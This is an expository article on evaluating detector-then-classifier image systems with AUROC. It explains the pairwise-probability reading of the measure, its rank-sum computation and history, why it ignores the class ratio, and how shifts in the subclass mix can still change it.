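# AUROC for a detector followed by a classifier: why class ratios do not affect it and what it leaves out

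## Systems that first detect and then classify

An image classifier learns a fixed list of classes from labelled examples and assigns every image to one of them, even when the image shows something else. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a user who uploads a selfie to a food classifier. The program should reject the selfie, but an ordinary classifier will label it as some dish. A common remedy is to put a detector before the classifier. The detector decides whether an input belongs to one of the training classes, and the classifier then names the class.

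Base samples are inputs from the training classes, and new samples are inputs from any other class. (Other terms in the literature are known and unknown, closed-set and open-set, or in-distribution and out-of-distribution samples.) The distinction depends on the class and has little to do with the style of the picture, so a pencil drawing of a cathedral is still a base sample if "cathedral" is a training class. Some researchers also want detectors to catch changes of style, but Yang and colleagues describe detecting new classes as the mainstream of the field.

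Researchers mostly judge the detector by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, and they judge the classifier by its accuracy. They disagree about whether AUROC is a good measure for a system that has both parts.

### One image, two decisions

*OpenworldAUC* (Hua, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides a convenient notation. The detector is a function r that gives each input a number between 0 and 1, and a higher number means that the input is more likely to belong to a base class. If r is above a threshold t, the system treats the input as base and passes it to a classifier g, which can choose only among the base classes. Otherwise, the system flags the input as new. Some systems then use a second classifier, h, to choose among new classes, while others only flag the input.

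The classifier itself can supply the detector score. A neural classifier usually ends in a softmax, a formula that turns its raw scores for the classes into positive numbers that add up to one. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) used the largest of these numbers as the detector score. This number is a poor measure of confidence. For example, a network for handwritten digits gave its top digit a probability of 91% when it was fed random noise. But base images still tended to score higher than new ones, which is enough for a usable detector.

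*Conditional Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2022) uses a collection of scene photographs in which "cathedral" and "arrival gate" are base classes, while "wind farm" and "train railway" are new. Suppose t is 0.5 and the system receives a photograph of a cathedral. If the photograph scores 0.8, it goes to g, which may label it correctly as "cathedral" or wrongly as "arrival gate". If it scores 0.4, the system flags it as new. A system without h then wrongly rejects the photograph, while a system with h gives it a wrong name, because h can only choose among new classes such as "wind farm" and "train railway".

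The system can get a photograph of a wind farm wrong in two ways. If the score is above 0.5, the photograph goes to g, which gives it the name of a base class, and that name is always wrong. If the score is 0.5 or below, the system correctly flags the photograph. A system without h has nothing more to do, but a system with h can still mislabel the photograph as "train railway".

There are therefore four kinds of error with h and three without it. If the detector sends an image to the wrong classifier, no later step can correct the mistake, because that classifier does not have the right name on its list. For example, g might have correctly named the cathedral that scored 0.4, but g never received it. If so, a test of g alone will count that photograph as a success even though the full system gets it wrong.

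### Three settings

Three research settings share this design, and they differ mainly in what they ask for after the flag.

Out-of-distribution detection requires the least of a system. *FA* (2025), a method for vision-language models, treats it as a binary classification of whether an image belongs to one of the learned classes. Yang and colleagues add the condition that the detector must not worsen the classification of base samples. A typical test uses one dataset as base, such as CIFAR-10 with its ten everyday categories, and an unrelated one as new, such as photographs of house numbers.

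In open-set recognition, a model must classify base samples but only has to reject new ones. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, describe the rejection as a "none of the above" decision. Their model returns probabilities for the known classes and a score for whether the image belongs to any of them. *OpenAUC* (2022) puts all new samples into one extra class, so no classifier h is needed. Researchers in this field usually test on a single dataset split into base and new classes, for instance six of the ten handwritten digits as base and four as new, and they discourage extra training data.

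Yang and colleagues regard open-set recognition and out-of-distribution detection as the same problem with different conventions, although out-of-distribution detection covers a broader range of tasks and methods. By 2024 the conventions had merged too, at least for vision-language models. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*, Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024) found no paper on open-set recognition with such models at the leading conferences and journals, and saw its benchmarks being used in out-of-distribution detection instead.

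In open-world prompt tuning, which depends on models such as CLIP, the system must also name the new samples. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million images paired with texts to predict which text belongs to which image, so that a picture and a fitting description have similar vectors. To classify a photograph, a user writes out the candidates ("A photo of a wind farm", "A photo of a cathedral"), and CLIP returns the one whose vector is most similar to that of the image. The user can therefore add a class by writing another line of text, without any training pictures.

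Prompt tuning adapts CLIP to a particular job without changing the model itself. It replaces the words around the class name with adjustable vectors and fits these to a few labelled images of each base class (sixteen in the experiments of Zhou and colleagues, 2022). The fitted vectors often work better for the base classes than for other classes. *DeCoOp* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024, a different group) therefore proposed open-world prompt tuning as a more realistic test. The prompt is tuned on base classes, and the model must then name the class of every image in a mix of base and new classes.

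Their basic method has two stages. First, untuned CLIP compares the image with all the class names, base and new. If the best match is a base name, the tuned classifier (g) then classifies the image; if it is a new name, untuned CLIP (h) does. In the fuller version, they train dedicated detectors. Because they have no images of new classes to train on, they treat some of the base classes as new, and repeat this with different splits until every base class has been treated as new at least once. They can use the same approach to set the threshold.

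Unlike ordinary out-of-distribution detection, open-world prompt tuning takes the names of the new classes as input. *COOkeD* (2025) describes prior knowledge of these names as an arguably unfair advantage in out-of-distribution detection. AUROCs from the two settings are therefore hard to compare, even on the same pictures. The label "open-world" does not reliably indicate whether a system is given the names. According to *CountGD++* (2025), it originally meant a system that marks unknown objects, obtains labels for them and learns them step by step, but many recent papers use it for systems that recognise unseen classes from names a user supplies. Open-world prompt tuning uses the term in the recent sense.

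The meaning of "new" has also changed. For CLIP, as Miyai and colleagues explain, a sample is out-of-distribution when it matches none of the class names the user has listed, whether or not similar pictures were in CLIP's original training data. CLIP may have been trained on thousands of pictures of wind farms, but that does not make h reliable. In *What Remains OOD?*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 37 vision-language models on 30,752 images chosen to lie far from common categories. Depending on the model, the share of images whose concept was recognised ranged from 1.3% to 79.8%. They counted a concept as recognised when the match between image and name exceeded a threshold set for each model. This is a different test from picking the right name from a short list, so the figures do not translate directly into accuracies for h.

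### From a threshold to a curve

Two rates describe a detector at a given threshold t. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of new samples that the system flags as new. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of base samples that it wrongly flags as new. Raising t can only add to the flagged samples, so neither rate can fall and both usually rise.

An invented test set of six images is enough to show this. Four are base samples, with scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and two are new samples, with scores 0.7 and 0.3. At t = 0.5 the system flags the base sample at 0.4 and the new sample at 0.3. One of two new samples gives a TPR of 1/2, and one of four base samples gives an FPR of 1/4. Moving t from the bottom of the scale to the top gives the following:

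| Threshold t | Sample added to the flagged ones | FPR | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.3 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | new, 0.3 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0.4 | base, 0.4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 0.6 | base, 0.6 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0.7 | new, 0.7 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 0.8 | base, 0.8 | 3/4 | 1 |
| 0.9 | base, 0.9 | 1 | 1 |

The ROC curve plots these pairs inside a square, with FPR along the bottom and TPR up the side. Here it starts in the lower left corner and goes straight up to half the height. It then runs right to the middle of the square, goes up to the top edge and follows that edge to the upper right corner. Each new sample produces a step up and each base sample a step to the right. (The threshold 0.5 adds no point of its own, since no score lies between 0.4 and 0.5.)

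AUROC is the area under this curve. In the example, the curve has height 1/2 over the left half and height 1 over the right half, so the AUROC is 1/4 + 1/2 = 3/4. A detector that ranks every base sample above every new one has an AUROC of 1, and random scores give about 1/2. AUROC also equals the probability that a randomly chosen base sample scores higher than a randomly chosen new one, with ties counted as half.

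Hendrycks and Gimpel adopted AUROC because accuracy is a bad way to compare detectors. If 95 of 100 images are base samples, a detector that never flags anything is 95% accurate. Any useful detector also needs a threshold, and the right threshold depends on how one weighs missed new samples against false alarms. AUROC covers all thresholds, so researchers don't have to choose one.

Papers differ in which group they call "positive". Yang and colleagues use the term for the base samples, while Hua and colleagues use it for the new ones, as the definitions above do. Calling the base samples positive would change the example's TPR at t = 0.5 to 3/4 and its FPR to 1/2. The area stays the same, as Hendrycks and Gimpel point out, provided that the scores change sign along with the labels. *OpenAUC* gives high scores to new samples instead, which also leaves the area unchanged once the comparison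 is reversed to match.

### Accuracy with the group already given

For the naming stage, the usual procedure comes from the 2022 paper by Zhou and colleagues. They took eleven image datasets, split the classes of each into two equal groups, tuned on one group and then tested on the two groups separately. Base accuracy is the share of base samples that g names correctly when it chooses among base names only. New accuracy is the share of new samples that get the right name in a choice among new names only. The harmonic mean combines them:

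H = 2 × base accuracy × new accuracy / (base accuracy + new accuracy)

It lies closer to the lower of the two figures than an ordinary average does, so a method cannot make up for doing poorly on one group by doing very well on the other. The averages over the eleven datasets, in per cent, show this effect. CoCoOp, which Zhou and colleagues developed to improve on the earlier tuning method CoOp, adjusts the prompt to each image.

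| Method | Base accuracy | New accuracy | H | Accuracy on the mixed classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, untuned | 69.34 | 74.22 | 71.70 | 65.22 |
| CoOp | 82.69 | 63.22 | 71.66 | 65.55 |
| CoCoOp | 80.47 | 71.69 | 75.83 | 69.13 |

CoOp gains more than 13 points on the base classes and loses 11 on the new ones, and H is the same as it was without tuning.

The last column comes from a separate experiment in the same paper, in which the methods had to choose among all the names, base and new together. CoCoOp's 69.13 is lower than both its base accuracy and its new accuracy because those two are measured after someone has sorted the images into the two groups, so the method never has to choose between "wind farm" and "cathedral". Zhou and colleagues (2024) object to this because nobody sorts the images for a system in use. *CoCoA-Mix* (2025) still measures accuracy on each group separately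 and reports the harmonic mean of the two.

*Reliable Neural Collapse Approximation for Open-World Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) computes the harmonic mean differently. It counts a new sample as correct if the system assigns it to the new group, regardless of which new class it belongs to. The accuracy on new samples is therefore a TPR, and the harmonic mean depends on how well the detector performs.

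### Two claims about AUROC

Hua and colleagues want a measure for open-world prompt tuning that reflects both detection and classification and does not depend on the class ratio (new samples divided by base samples). They criticize the harmonic mean for leaving out the detector. They claim that AUROC does not depend on the class ratio but also does not measure the classifier's performance. *OpenAUC* made both points about AUROC in open-set recognition three years earlier.

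AUROC does not depend on the ratio of classes. This is a reason to use it, because nobody knows in advance how many new images a system will receive. But AUROC also does not measure how well the classifier performs, and Hua and colleagues give this as their reason for replacing it with their own measure, OpenworldAUC, which scores the two stages together.

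## The area under the ROC curve as a probability about pairs

Written as a formula, the pairwise reading of AUROC is

AUROC = P(r(base) > r(new)) + ½ × P(r(base) = r(new))

The proof only requires counting.

### Adding up the strips

Suppose a test set has B base samples and N new samples, and no two share a score. As the threshold t rises past the scores one at a time, each new sample moves the curve up by 1/N, which adds no area, and each base sample moves it right by 1/B, which adds a strip of width 1/B.

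The height of the strip is the current TPR, the share of new samples that t has already passed. These are the new samples that score lower than this base sample. If there are k of them, the strip has the area

(1/B) × (k/N) = k / (B × N)

Here k is the number of new samples that this base sample outscores. The strips of all the base samples therefore add up to the number of correctly ordered pairs divided by the total number of pairs, B × N. This fraction is the probability that a random pair is in the right order.

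The six-sample example has these strips:

| Base sample | New samples with a lower score | Height of the strip | Area of the strip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 and 0.7 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 and 0.7 | 1 | 1/4 |

Six of the eight pairs are in order, so the area is 6/8 = 0.75. In the other two, the new sample at 0.7 outscores the base samples at 0.4 and 0.6.

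If a base sample and a new sample have the same score, t passes both at once and the curve moves right and up in a single step. A straight line joins the two points, forming a sloping edge. If b base samples and n new samples share the score, the area under this edge is a rectangle with a triangle on top. The rectangle covers the new samples with higher scores, as before. The triangle is b/B wide and n/N high, so its area is ½ × (b × n) / (B × N), which is half a count for each tied pair. For example, if the new sample at 0.7 scored 0.6 instead, it would tie with one base sample and outscore only the one at 0.4. The count would be 6½ and the AUROC 0.8125.

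Ties matter most when scores can take only a few values. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curve*, used CT images from 109 patients with neurological problems. Of these images, 58 were normal and 51 abnormal, which gives 58 × 51 = 2,958 pairs of one normal and one abnormal image. A single reader rated each image from 1 (definitely normal) to 5 (definitely abnormal). We can calculate from the table of ratings that the abnormal image had the higher rating in 2,487 pairs and that the ratings were equal in 310. Counting each tie as half gives 2,642 / 2,958 = 0.893, which equals the area under the ROC curve when its points are joined by straight lines. The fraction would be 0.841 if ties counted as errors and 0.946 if they counted as successes.

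A smooth curve fitted to the same ratings, assuming that both groups follow bell-shaped distributions, had an area of 0.911. Hanley and McNeil attribute the difference to the coarse rating scale. Finer ratings would produce fewer ties and bring the two areas closer together.

The identity also holds for a whole population of inputs, with an integral in place of the sum. Let F(t) be the probability that a base sample scores at or below t, and G(t) the same probability for a new sample. F is then the FPR and G the TPR. If ties have probability zero, the area is

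AUROC = ∫ G(t) dF(t)

This is the probability that a new sample scores below t, averaged over the scores t of all base samples. According to Hanley and McNeil, the proof's most important feature is that it assumes nothing about the shape of the two distributions.

### Computing it from ranks

There is a quicker way to count the pairs. Sort all the samples by score and number them from the lowest up:

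| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Group | new | base | base | new | base | base |

The ranks of the base samples add up to 2 + 3 + 5 + 6 = 16. Subtracting 4 × 5 / 2 = 10 leaves 6, and dividing by 4 × 2 gives 0.75 again. In general, if R is the sum of the base ranks,

AUROC = (R − B(B + 1)/2) / (B × N)

The subtraction works because a sample's rank is the number of samples at or below it. Among the base samples alone, the lowest has one at or below it (itself), the next has two, and so on, for a total of 1 + 2 + ... + B = B(B + 1)/2. The rest of the base samples' rank sum counts the pairs in which a new sample scores below a base sample, which are the correctly ordered pairs. Samples with equal scores share the average of their ranks, so each tied pair counts as half.

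Sorting takes much less computation than comparing every pair. With 10,000 base samples and 10,000 new ones there are 100 million pairs, but sorting the 20,000 scores takes roughly 300,000 comparisons, and the ranks can then be read off in one pass. Brogueira and Figueiredo (2025) point out in *LxCIM* that measures based on ranks need the entire test set at once, because an additional sample can change the rank of every other sample. Accuracy, by contrast, can be updated with a running count as each sample arrives.

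### Where the identity comes from

Statisticians counted pairs in this way before anyone connected the count with ROC curves. In 1945, Frank Wilcoxon published a test based on rank sums for two samples of equal size. In *On a Test of Whether one of Two Random Variables is Stochastically Larger*, Mann and Whitney (1947) proposed an equivalent statistic, U, and worked out its probabilities for samples of unequal size as well. They wanted to test whether two sets of measurements come from the same distribution.

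According to Berry, Mielke and Johnston (2012), in *The Two-sample Rank-sum Test*, Mann and Whitney put all the measurements in order and counted the x's that come after each y. With x for base and y for new, the six-sample example becomes y x x y x x. Four x's follow the first y and two follow the second, so U is 6. AUROC is U divided by the number of pairs.

Berry and colleagues also list all 15 possible orders of four x's and two y's. If the scores are unrelated to the groups, each order is equally likely. The average U over the 15 orders is 4, half of the eight pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.5. Four of the orders have a U of 6 or more, so a detector that assigned scores at random would get an AUROC of at least 0.75 on a test set this small about a quarter of the time.

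Mann and Whitney assumed continuous distributions, where ties have probability zero. Hemelrijk (1952), in *Note on Wilcoxon's Two-Sample Test When Ties Are Present*, extended U to tied data through its relation to a measure of rank correlation. That measure scores each pair as +1, −1, or 0 for a tie, so a tie counts as ½ in U.

The Mann-Whitney statistic, as it is usually called, is named after only two of its many inventors. Berry and colleagues count at least six independent inventions of the test in the 1940s and early 1950s. They add that Gustav Deuchler suggested essentially the same approach as Mann and Whitney in 1914.

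Separately, engineers used the ROC curve to analyse radar receivers during the Second World War, hence the name "receiver operating characteristic", and psychologists later used it to study perception. In one kind of experiment, a listener hears either plain noise or noise with a faint signal in it, and reports whether there was a signal. In another, the two-alternative forced choice, the listener hears both and must pick the one with the signal. Macmillan and Creelman (1996), in *Triangles in ROC Space*, credit David Green with proving in 1964 that the area under the ROC curve from the first experiment equals the proportion of correct choices that an unbiased listener would make in the second. Hanley and McNeil cite *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics*, the 1966 book by Green and John Swets, for the same result. A forced-choice trial is a random pair with one member from each group,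 so this result already interprets the area as a probability about pairs.

Hanley and McNeil credit Bamber (1975), in *The Area above the Ordinal Dominance Graph*, with recognising the close connection between this probability and the Mann-Whitney statistic. They explained the connection to radiologists, who had mostly been judging their ROC curves by eye. When a radiologist rates images one at a time, an investigator can compute the area from the ratings by forming all the possible pairs and working out which image the radiologist would have picked in each.

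Hendrycks and Gimpel brought the measure into out-of-distribution detection, together with a set of standard test tasks. They gave the pairwise reading in one sentence, and they used Wilcoxon's test to check that their AUROCs differed from those of random scores. Ten years later, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, still describe AUROC as the standard metric for the task. They state the same identity for scores that are high for new samples: the area is the chance that a random new input outscores a random base input.

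Paplhám and colleagues also identify the best possible detector. It would score each input by the ratio of its likelihood among new samples to its likelihood among base samples. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, thresholding this ratio achieves the highest possible TPR at every FPR, so no other detector can have a larger AUROC. If some inputs could come from either group, even this ideal detector has an AUROC below 1. In practice, nobody knows the two distributions, so real detectors can only approximate the ratio.

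### Only the order of the scores matters

AUROC depends only on which score in each pair is higher, not on the size of the difference, so it stays the same under any strictly increasing transformation of r, such as squaring scores that lie between 0 and 1. Macmillan and Creelman compare such a transformation to stretching a rubber sheet on which the two score distributions are drawn. Stretching the sheet sideways, even unevenly, changes the shapes of the distributions but not the share of each that lies beyond the threshold, because the threshold moves with the sheet.

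Rescaling the scores can change a system's decisions if its threshold stays fixed. If all six scores in the example were divided by ten, the AUROC would still be 0.75, but a system that kept its threshold at 0.5 would now flag every image as new.

The transformation must be strictly increasing, because one that merges different scores creates ties. It is easy to make this mistake by computing AUROC from the detector's decisions instead of its scores. At t = 0.5, the example has three base samples and one new sample above the threshold, and one of each below it. Three pairs are in order, four are tied and one is in the wrong order, so the AUROC of the decisions is (3 + 4/2) / 8 = 0.625. For any detector with only two possible outputs, the area is (1 + TPR − FPR) / 2.

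Since only the order matters, AUROC cannot show whether a detector is calibrated. A score is calibrated if it works as a probability, so that 80% of the inputs with a score of 0.8 really are base samples. The results of Hendrycks and Gimpel show how far apart ranking and confidence can be. They report the average probability that a network gave to its top class when it received new images:

| Base images | New images | Average top probability for new images | AUROC |
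|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Random noise (uniform) | 83% | 99% |
| Handwritten digits | Typeface characters | 92% | 85% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 everyday categories) | Scene photographs | 56% | 91% |

The digit network assigned very high confidence to pure noise, but it assigned even higher confidence to nearly all the real digits, so its AUROC was almost perfect. The network for everyday categories assigned much lower confidence to its new images, but its AUROC was lower because it separated them less reliably from familiar images.

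Brogueira and Figueiredo write that calibration does not affect rank-based measures. This is true when the calibration is an increasing function of the detector score. Temperature scaling, a widely used method, instead divides the classifier's raw scores by a constant before the softmax, which can change the order of the images. For example, if a three-class classifier gives one image raw scores of 10, 9 and 0 and another 10, 8 and 8, their largest softmax probabilities are 0.73 and 0.79. After the raw scores are divided by ten, the probabilities are 0.44 and 0.38, so the first image now ranks higher. Temperature scaling can therefore change the AUROC of a detector that uses the largest softmax probability.

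The pairwise reading also explains why either group can be called positive, as long as the scores change sign when the labels are swapped. A base sample that scored higher than a new one then scores lower, which is now the correct order, so every pair keeps its status. If a researcher swaps the labels but doesn't change the sign of the scores, every correct pair becomes an error and the AUROC becomes one minus its true value (0.25 in the example). An AUROC far below 0.5 therefore often means that someone has mixed up the direction of the scores.

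A detector whose scores are unrelated to the groups has an AUROC of 0.5, since either member of a pair is equally likely to score higher. The AUROC can also be 0.5 when the scores do depend on the group. This happens, for example, if all base samples score 0.5, while half of the new samples score 0.2 and the other half 0.8. A rule with two thresholds could separate these groups perfectly, but AUROC only covers rules with one threshold, which cannot.

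### Two misreadings of 0.9

Hendrycks and Gimpel offer a rough scale for AUROC, from "excellent" for 90 to 100% down to "fail" for 50 to 60%, and they call it debatable and imprecise. An AUROC of 0.9 means that the detector correctly ranks 90% of pairs with one member from each group, not that it sorts 90% of inputs correctly. A detector in use receives one input at a time and has to compare that input's score with a threshold, which is usually harder than ranking a pair.

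The CT ratings, for example, have an AUROC of 0.893, but no cut-off on the five-point scale classifies more than 89 of the 109 images (82%) correctly. An idealised detector with an AUROC of 0.9 also classifies about 82% of cases correctly at its best threshold, if the two groups are equally large and their scores follow bell curves of equal width.

Accuracy can also be higher than AUROC. Suppose there are ten base samples and ten new ones, and nine of the new samples score below every base sample while the tenth scores above them all. Then 90 of the 100 pairs are in order, and a threshold just below the base samples classifies 19 of the 20 inputs correctly, or 95%. For groups of equal size, this is the highest accuracy possible with an AUROC of 0.9. The lowest possible accuracy at the best threshold is about 78%, which occurs when the curve runs parallel to the diagonal, 0.55 above it, until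 it reaches the top of the square. Accuracy and AUROC are equal for a detector with only two possible outputs and groups of equal size, because both are then (1 + TPR − FPR) / 2.

The other misreading is to treat an AUROC of 0.9 as a detection rate, as if the system caught 90% of new samples at some particular setting. In the six-sample example the AUROC is 0.75, but with two new samples the TPR can only be 0, 1/2 or 1. The AUROC is the mean TPR when the threshold is set at the score of each base sample in turn. A system in use has one threshold, and its TPR there can be far from this mean. If the CT reader calls every image rated 4 or 5 abnormal, the reader catches 86% of the abnormal images and raises a false alarm on 22% of the normal ones. If only a 5 counts as abnormal, the figures are 65% and 3%. Both settings are points on the same ROC curve, which has an AUROC of 0.893.

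## Why the class ratio drops out, and when it does not

The proportion of base to new samples varies widely between test sets. *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (Hermary, Mejri and Aouada, 2026) lists the share of anomalies in benchmarks for a closely related task, where a system learns what normal data look like and flags everything else. In one archive of time series, 0.19% of the measurements are anomalous. In a test built from CIFAR-10, one of the ten categories counts as normal and the other nine as anomalous, so 90% of the images are anomalous. In VisA, a collection of industrial inspection photographs, 55.5% of the images show a defect, but only 0.61% of the pixels belong to one.

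The class ratio in a benchmark depends on how someone built it, and a system in use may meet a quite different ratio. If AUROC changed with the class ratio, a detector's result would partly depend on that choice. The pairwise reading of AUROC explains why it does not change, and on what condition.

### The argument

1. AUROC is the probability that a random pair is in the right order.
2. Every such pair has exactly one member from each group, however large the groups are.
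3. The probability therefore depends only on two distributions: the scores of base samples and the scores of new samples.
4. Adding or removing samples changes the size of a group but not the distribution of its scores.

It follows that AUROC does not depend on the class ratio.

The six-sample example shows this in numbers. Its base samples score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and its new samples score 0.7 and 0.3. Suppose we replace each new sample with ten copies of itself:

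| | Original set | Ten copies of each new sample |
|---|---|---|
| Base samples | 4 | 4 |
| New samples | 2 | 20 |
| Class ratio | 0.5 | 5 |
| Pairs in order | 6 of 8 | 60 of 80 |
| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Samples sorted correctly at t = 0.5 | 4 of 6 (67%) | 13 of 24 (54%) |

The ROC curve does not change. Each new sample now moves it up by 1/20 instead of 1/2, but ten of them do so at the same threshold, so the total rise there is still 1/2. The share of correctly sorted samples falls because the detector sorts three of the four base samples correctly but only half of the new ones, and the copies give the new ones more weight.

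The integral for AUROC, ∫ G(t) dF(t), also has no term for the size of either group. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* that AUROC equals one minus the average FPR when the threshold is set to the score of each new sample in turn. In the example, the FPR is 1/2 at the score 0.7 and 0 at 0.3, so the average is 1/4 and the AUROC is again 0.75. They also derive the matching formula for the area under the precision-recall curve, where precision is the share of flagged samples that really are new. That formula has the share of base samples as a factor, so the class ratio affects that area.

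Any measure computed only from TPR and FPR, including AUROC, is independent of the class ratio, because each rate is computed within one group. Base accuracy, new accuracy and their harmonic mean are independent of it for the same reason. Nikolopoulos (2025), in *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts*, uses this fact to design a measure for rare events such as credit defaults: TPR / (α × FPR + 1 − α), where α expresses how much the user minds false alarms.

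If the distribution of scores within each group stays fixed, AUROC does not change as new inputs become rarer. A detector with an AUROC of 0.75 keeps it even when only one input in a million is new. Nikolopoulos explicitly assumes fixed distributions, but then writes that AUROC "saturates near unity" as events become rarer and can no longer be used to distinguish models. This does not follow from the assumption. If a detector's true AUROC does climb towards one as new inputs become rarer, the distributions must have changed, for example because only the most obvious new inputs remain.

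### Overall accuracy follows the ratio

Overall accuracy is the share of all samples that end with the correct class when the system must also work out the group itself. It is a weighted average:

overall accuracy = P(base) × base success rate + P(new) × new success rate

P(base) and P(new) are the shares of base and new samples in the test set. The base success rate is the share of base samples that the whole system labels correctly, and the new success rate is the same for new samples. The class ratio sets the weights of the two rates but does not affect the rates themselves.

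Hua and colleagues measured the effect on two datasets, DTD (photographs of textures) and Flowers102 (photographs of flowers). They used TCP, an existing prompt-tuning method, and changed only the test set. To get ratios above 1, they kept all the new samples and removed base samples. To get ratios below 1, they kept all the base samples and removed new ones. All figures are percentages except the ratio:

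| Class ratio | AUROC, textures | Overall accuracy, textures | Calculated from fixed success rates | AUROC, flowers | Overall accuracy, flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80.42 | 40.94 | 40.9 | 92.84 | 72.77 |
| 5 | 78.61 | 43.72 | 43.4 | 94.00 | 74.25 |
| 3 | 78.84 | 45.45 | 46.2 | 93.53 | 75.18 |
| 2 | 78.62 | 49.76 | 48.9 | 94.40 | 77.59 |
| 1 | 78.47 | 54.61 | 54.3 | 94.05 | 80.97 |
| 0.7 | 78.03 | 57.40 | 57.2 | 94.09 | 83.16 |
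| 0.5 | 78.47 | 59.77 | 59.8 | 94.17 | 84.81 |
| 0.3 | 78.90 | 63.33 | 63.2 | 94.67 | 87.71 |
| 0.2 | 78.68 | 64.94 | 65.3 | 94.39 | 89.31 |
| 0.1 | 77.69 | 67.74 | 67.7 | 94.78 | 91.33 |

On the textures, overall accuracy rises by almost 27 points from the top row to the bottom row, while AUROC stays between 77.7 and 80.4. On the flowers, overall accuracy rises by more than 18 points, while AUROC stays between 92.8 and 94.8.

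The weighted average accounts for nearly all of this climb. At a ratio of 10, one sample in eleven is a base sample, and at a ratio of 0.1, ten in eleven are. The top and bottom rows for the textures therefore give two equations with two unknowns:

(base success rate + 10 × new success rate) / 11 = 40.94

(10 × base success rate + new success rate) / 11 = 67.74

The solution is a base success rate of about 70.7% and a new success rate of about 38.0%. With these rates fixed, the formula comes within 0.9 points of each of the eight rows in between, which were not used to calculate them. For the flowers, the same method gives about 93.4% and 70.7%, and the largest error is 1.2 points. TCP scores higher on textures in the bottom row than in the top one because a larger share of the images are base-class images, not because it recognises textures any better.

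On the full set of textures, TCP's base accuracy is 81.85% and its new accuracy is 55.80%. Accuracy therefore falls by about 11 points on base images and 18 on new ones when the classifier must choose among names from both groups.

The two measures in the table use slightly different detectors. For overall accuracy, the system picks the best match among all the names, in effect comparing the best base name with the best new name. For AUROC, Hua and colleagues use the highest probability of any base name as the detector score. The AUROC figures therefore do not exactly describe the sorting used in overall accuracy. This does not affect the comparison, since each detector stays the same from row to row.

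The ratio can also change which of two systems scores higher. Suppose system A classifies 80% of base samples and 30% of new ones correctly, while system B classifies 60% of both correctly. B has an overall accuracy of 60% at any ratio. A reaches 75% when the ratio of new to base samples is 0.1, but only 35% when it is 10. The two systems are level at two new samples for every three base samples, and B scores higher when the proportion of new samples is larger than that.

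Whether this is a fault depends on the purpose. Hua and colleagues reject overall accuracy because nobody knows the ratio in advance, but a user who does know it may want that figure. Hermary and colleagues note that practitioners of anomaly detection generally avoid measures that reweight the two groups equally, because such measures do not reflect the proportions that a system meets in operation.

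Hua and colleagues removed samples at random, which leaves the distribution of scores in each group unchanged apart from chance. The table therefore confirms the arithmetic, but it cannot show whether the distributions stay the same when the ratio changes for other reasons.

### When the mix inside a group changes

Webb and Ting (2005), in *On the Application of ROC Analysis to Predict Classification Performance*, warned against using ROC curves to predict how a classifier will perform at a different class ratio. They wrote that the prediction fails when the classes contain subclasses that become more or less common at different rates, or when the classifier's input attributes are causes of the class.

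The six-sample example shows the problem with subclasses. If we replace only the new sample at 0.7 with ten copies, the set has eleven new samples and a class ratio of 11/4. Of its 44 pairs, 24 are in order, so the AUROC falls from 0.75 to 0.55. If we instead replace only the sample at 0.3 with ten copies, the class ratio is still 11/4, but 42 of the 44 pairs are in order and the AUROC rises from 0.75 to 0.95.

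In general, AUROC is a weighted average over pairs of subclasses. To draw a random pair, one can first draw a base class and a new class and then a sample from each. This gives

AUROC = Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢ × vⱼ × Aᵢⱼ

Here wᵢ is the share of base class i among the base samples, vⱼ is the share of new class j among the new samples, and Aᵢⱼ is the AUROC for these two classes alone. The total numbers of base and new samples do not appear in the formula, so their ratio does not affect AUROC. However, changing the class shares within the two groups can move AUROC anywhere between the lowest and the highest Aᵢⱼ.

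Take a detector for scene photographs that meets two kinds of new image. Pictures of house numbers are easy to tell from the base classes, with an AUROC of 0.99, and unfamiliar kinds of scene are hard, with an AUROC of 0.70. If the new images are an even mix, the overall AUROC is 0.845. If 90% of them are unfamiliar scenes, it is

0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.70 = 0.729

A second detector that scores 0.85 on house numbers and 0.80 on scenes would rank below the first on the even mix, where it would score 0.825, but above it on the hard mix, where it would score 0.805. So changing the mix can reverse the ranking of two detectors, just as changing the class ratio can reverse their ranking by overall accuracy.

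Differences of this size occur in practice. The digit network that Hendrycks and Gimpel tested did 14 points better against random noise than against typeface characters. By comparison, a hundredfold change in the class ratio moved TCP's AUROC by less than 3 points on the textures and less than 2 on the flowers.

### Webb and Ting against Fawcett and Flach

Tom Fawcett and Peter Flach replied to Webb and Ting in the same issue of *Machine Learning*. In *A Response to Webb and Ting's On the Application of ROC Analysis* (2005), they accept much of the criticism but argue that it applies mainly to one type of problem.

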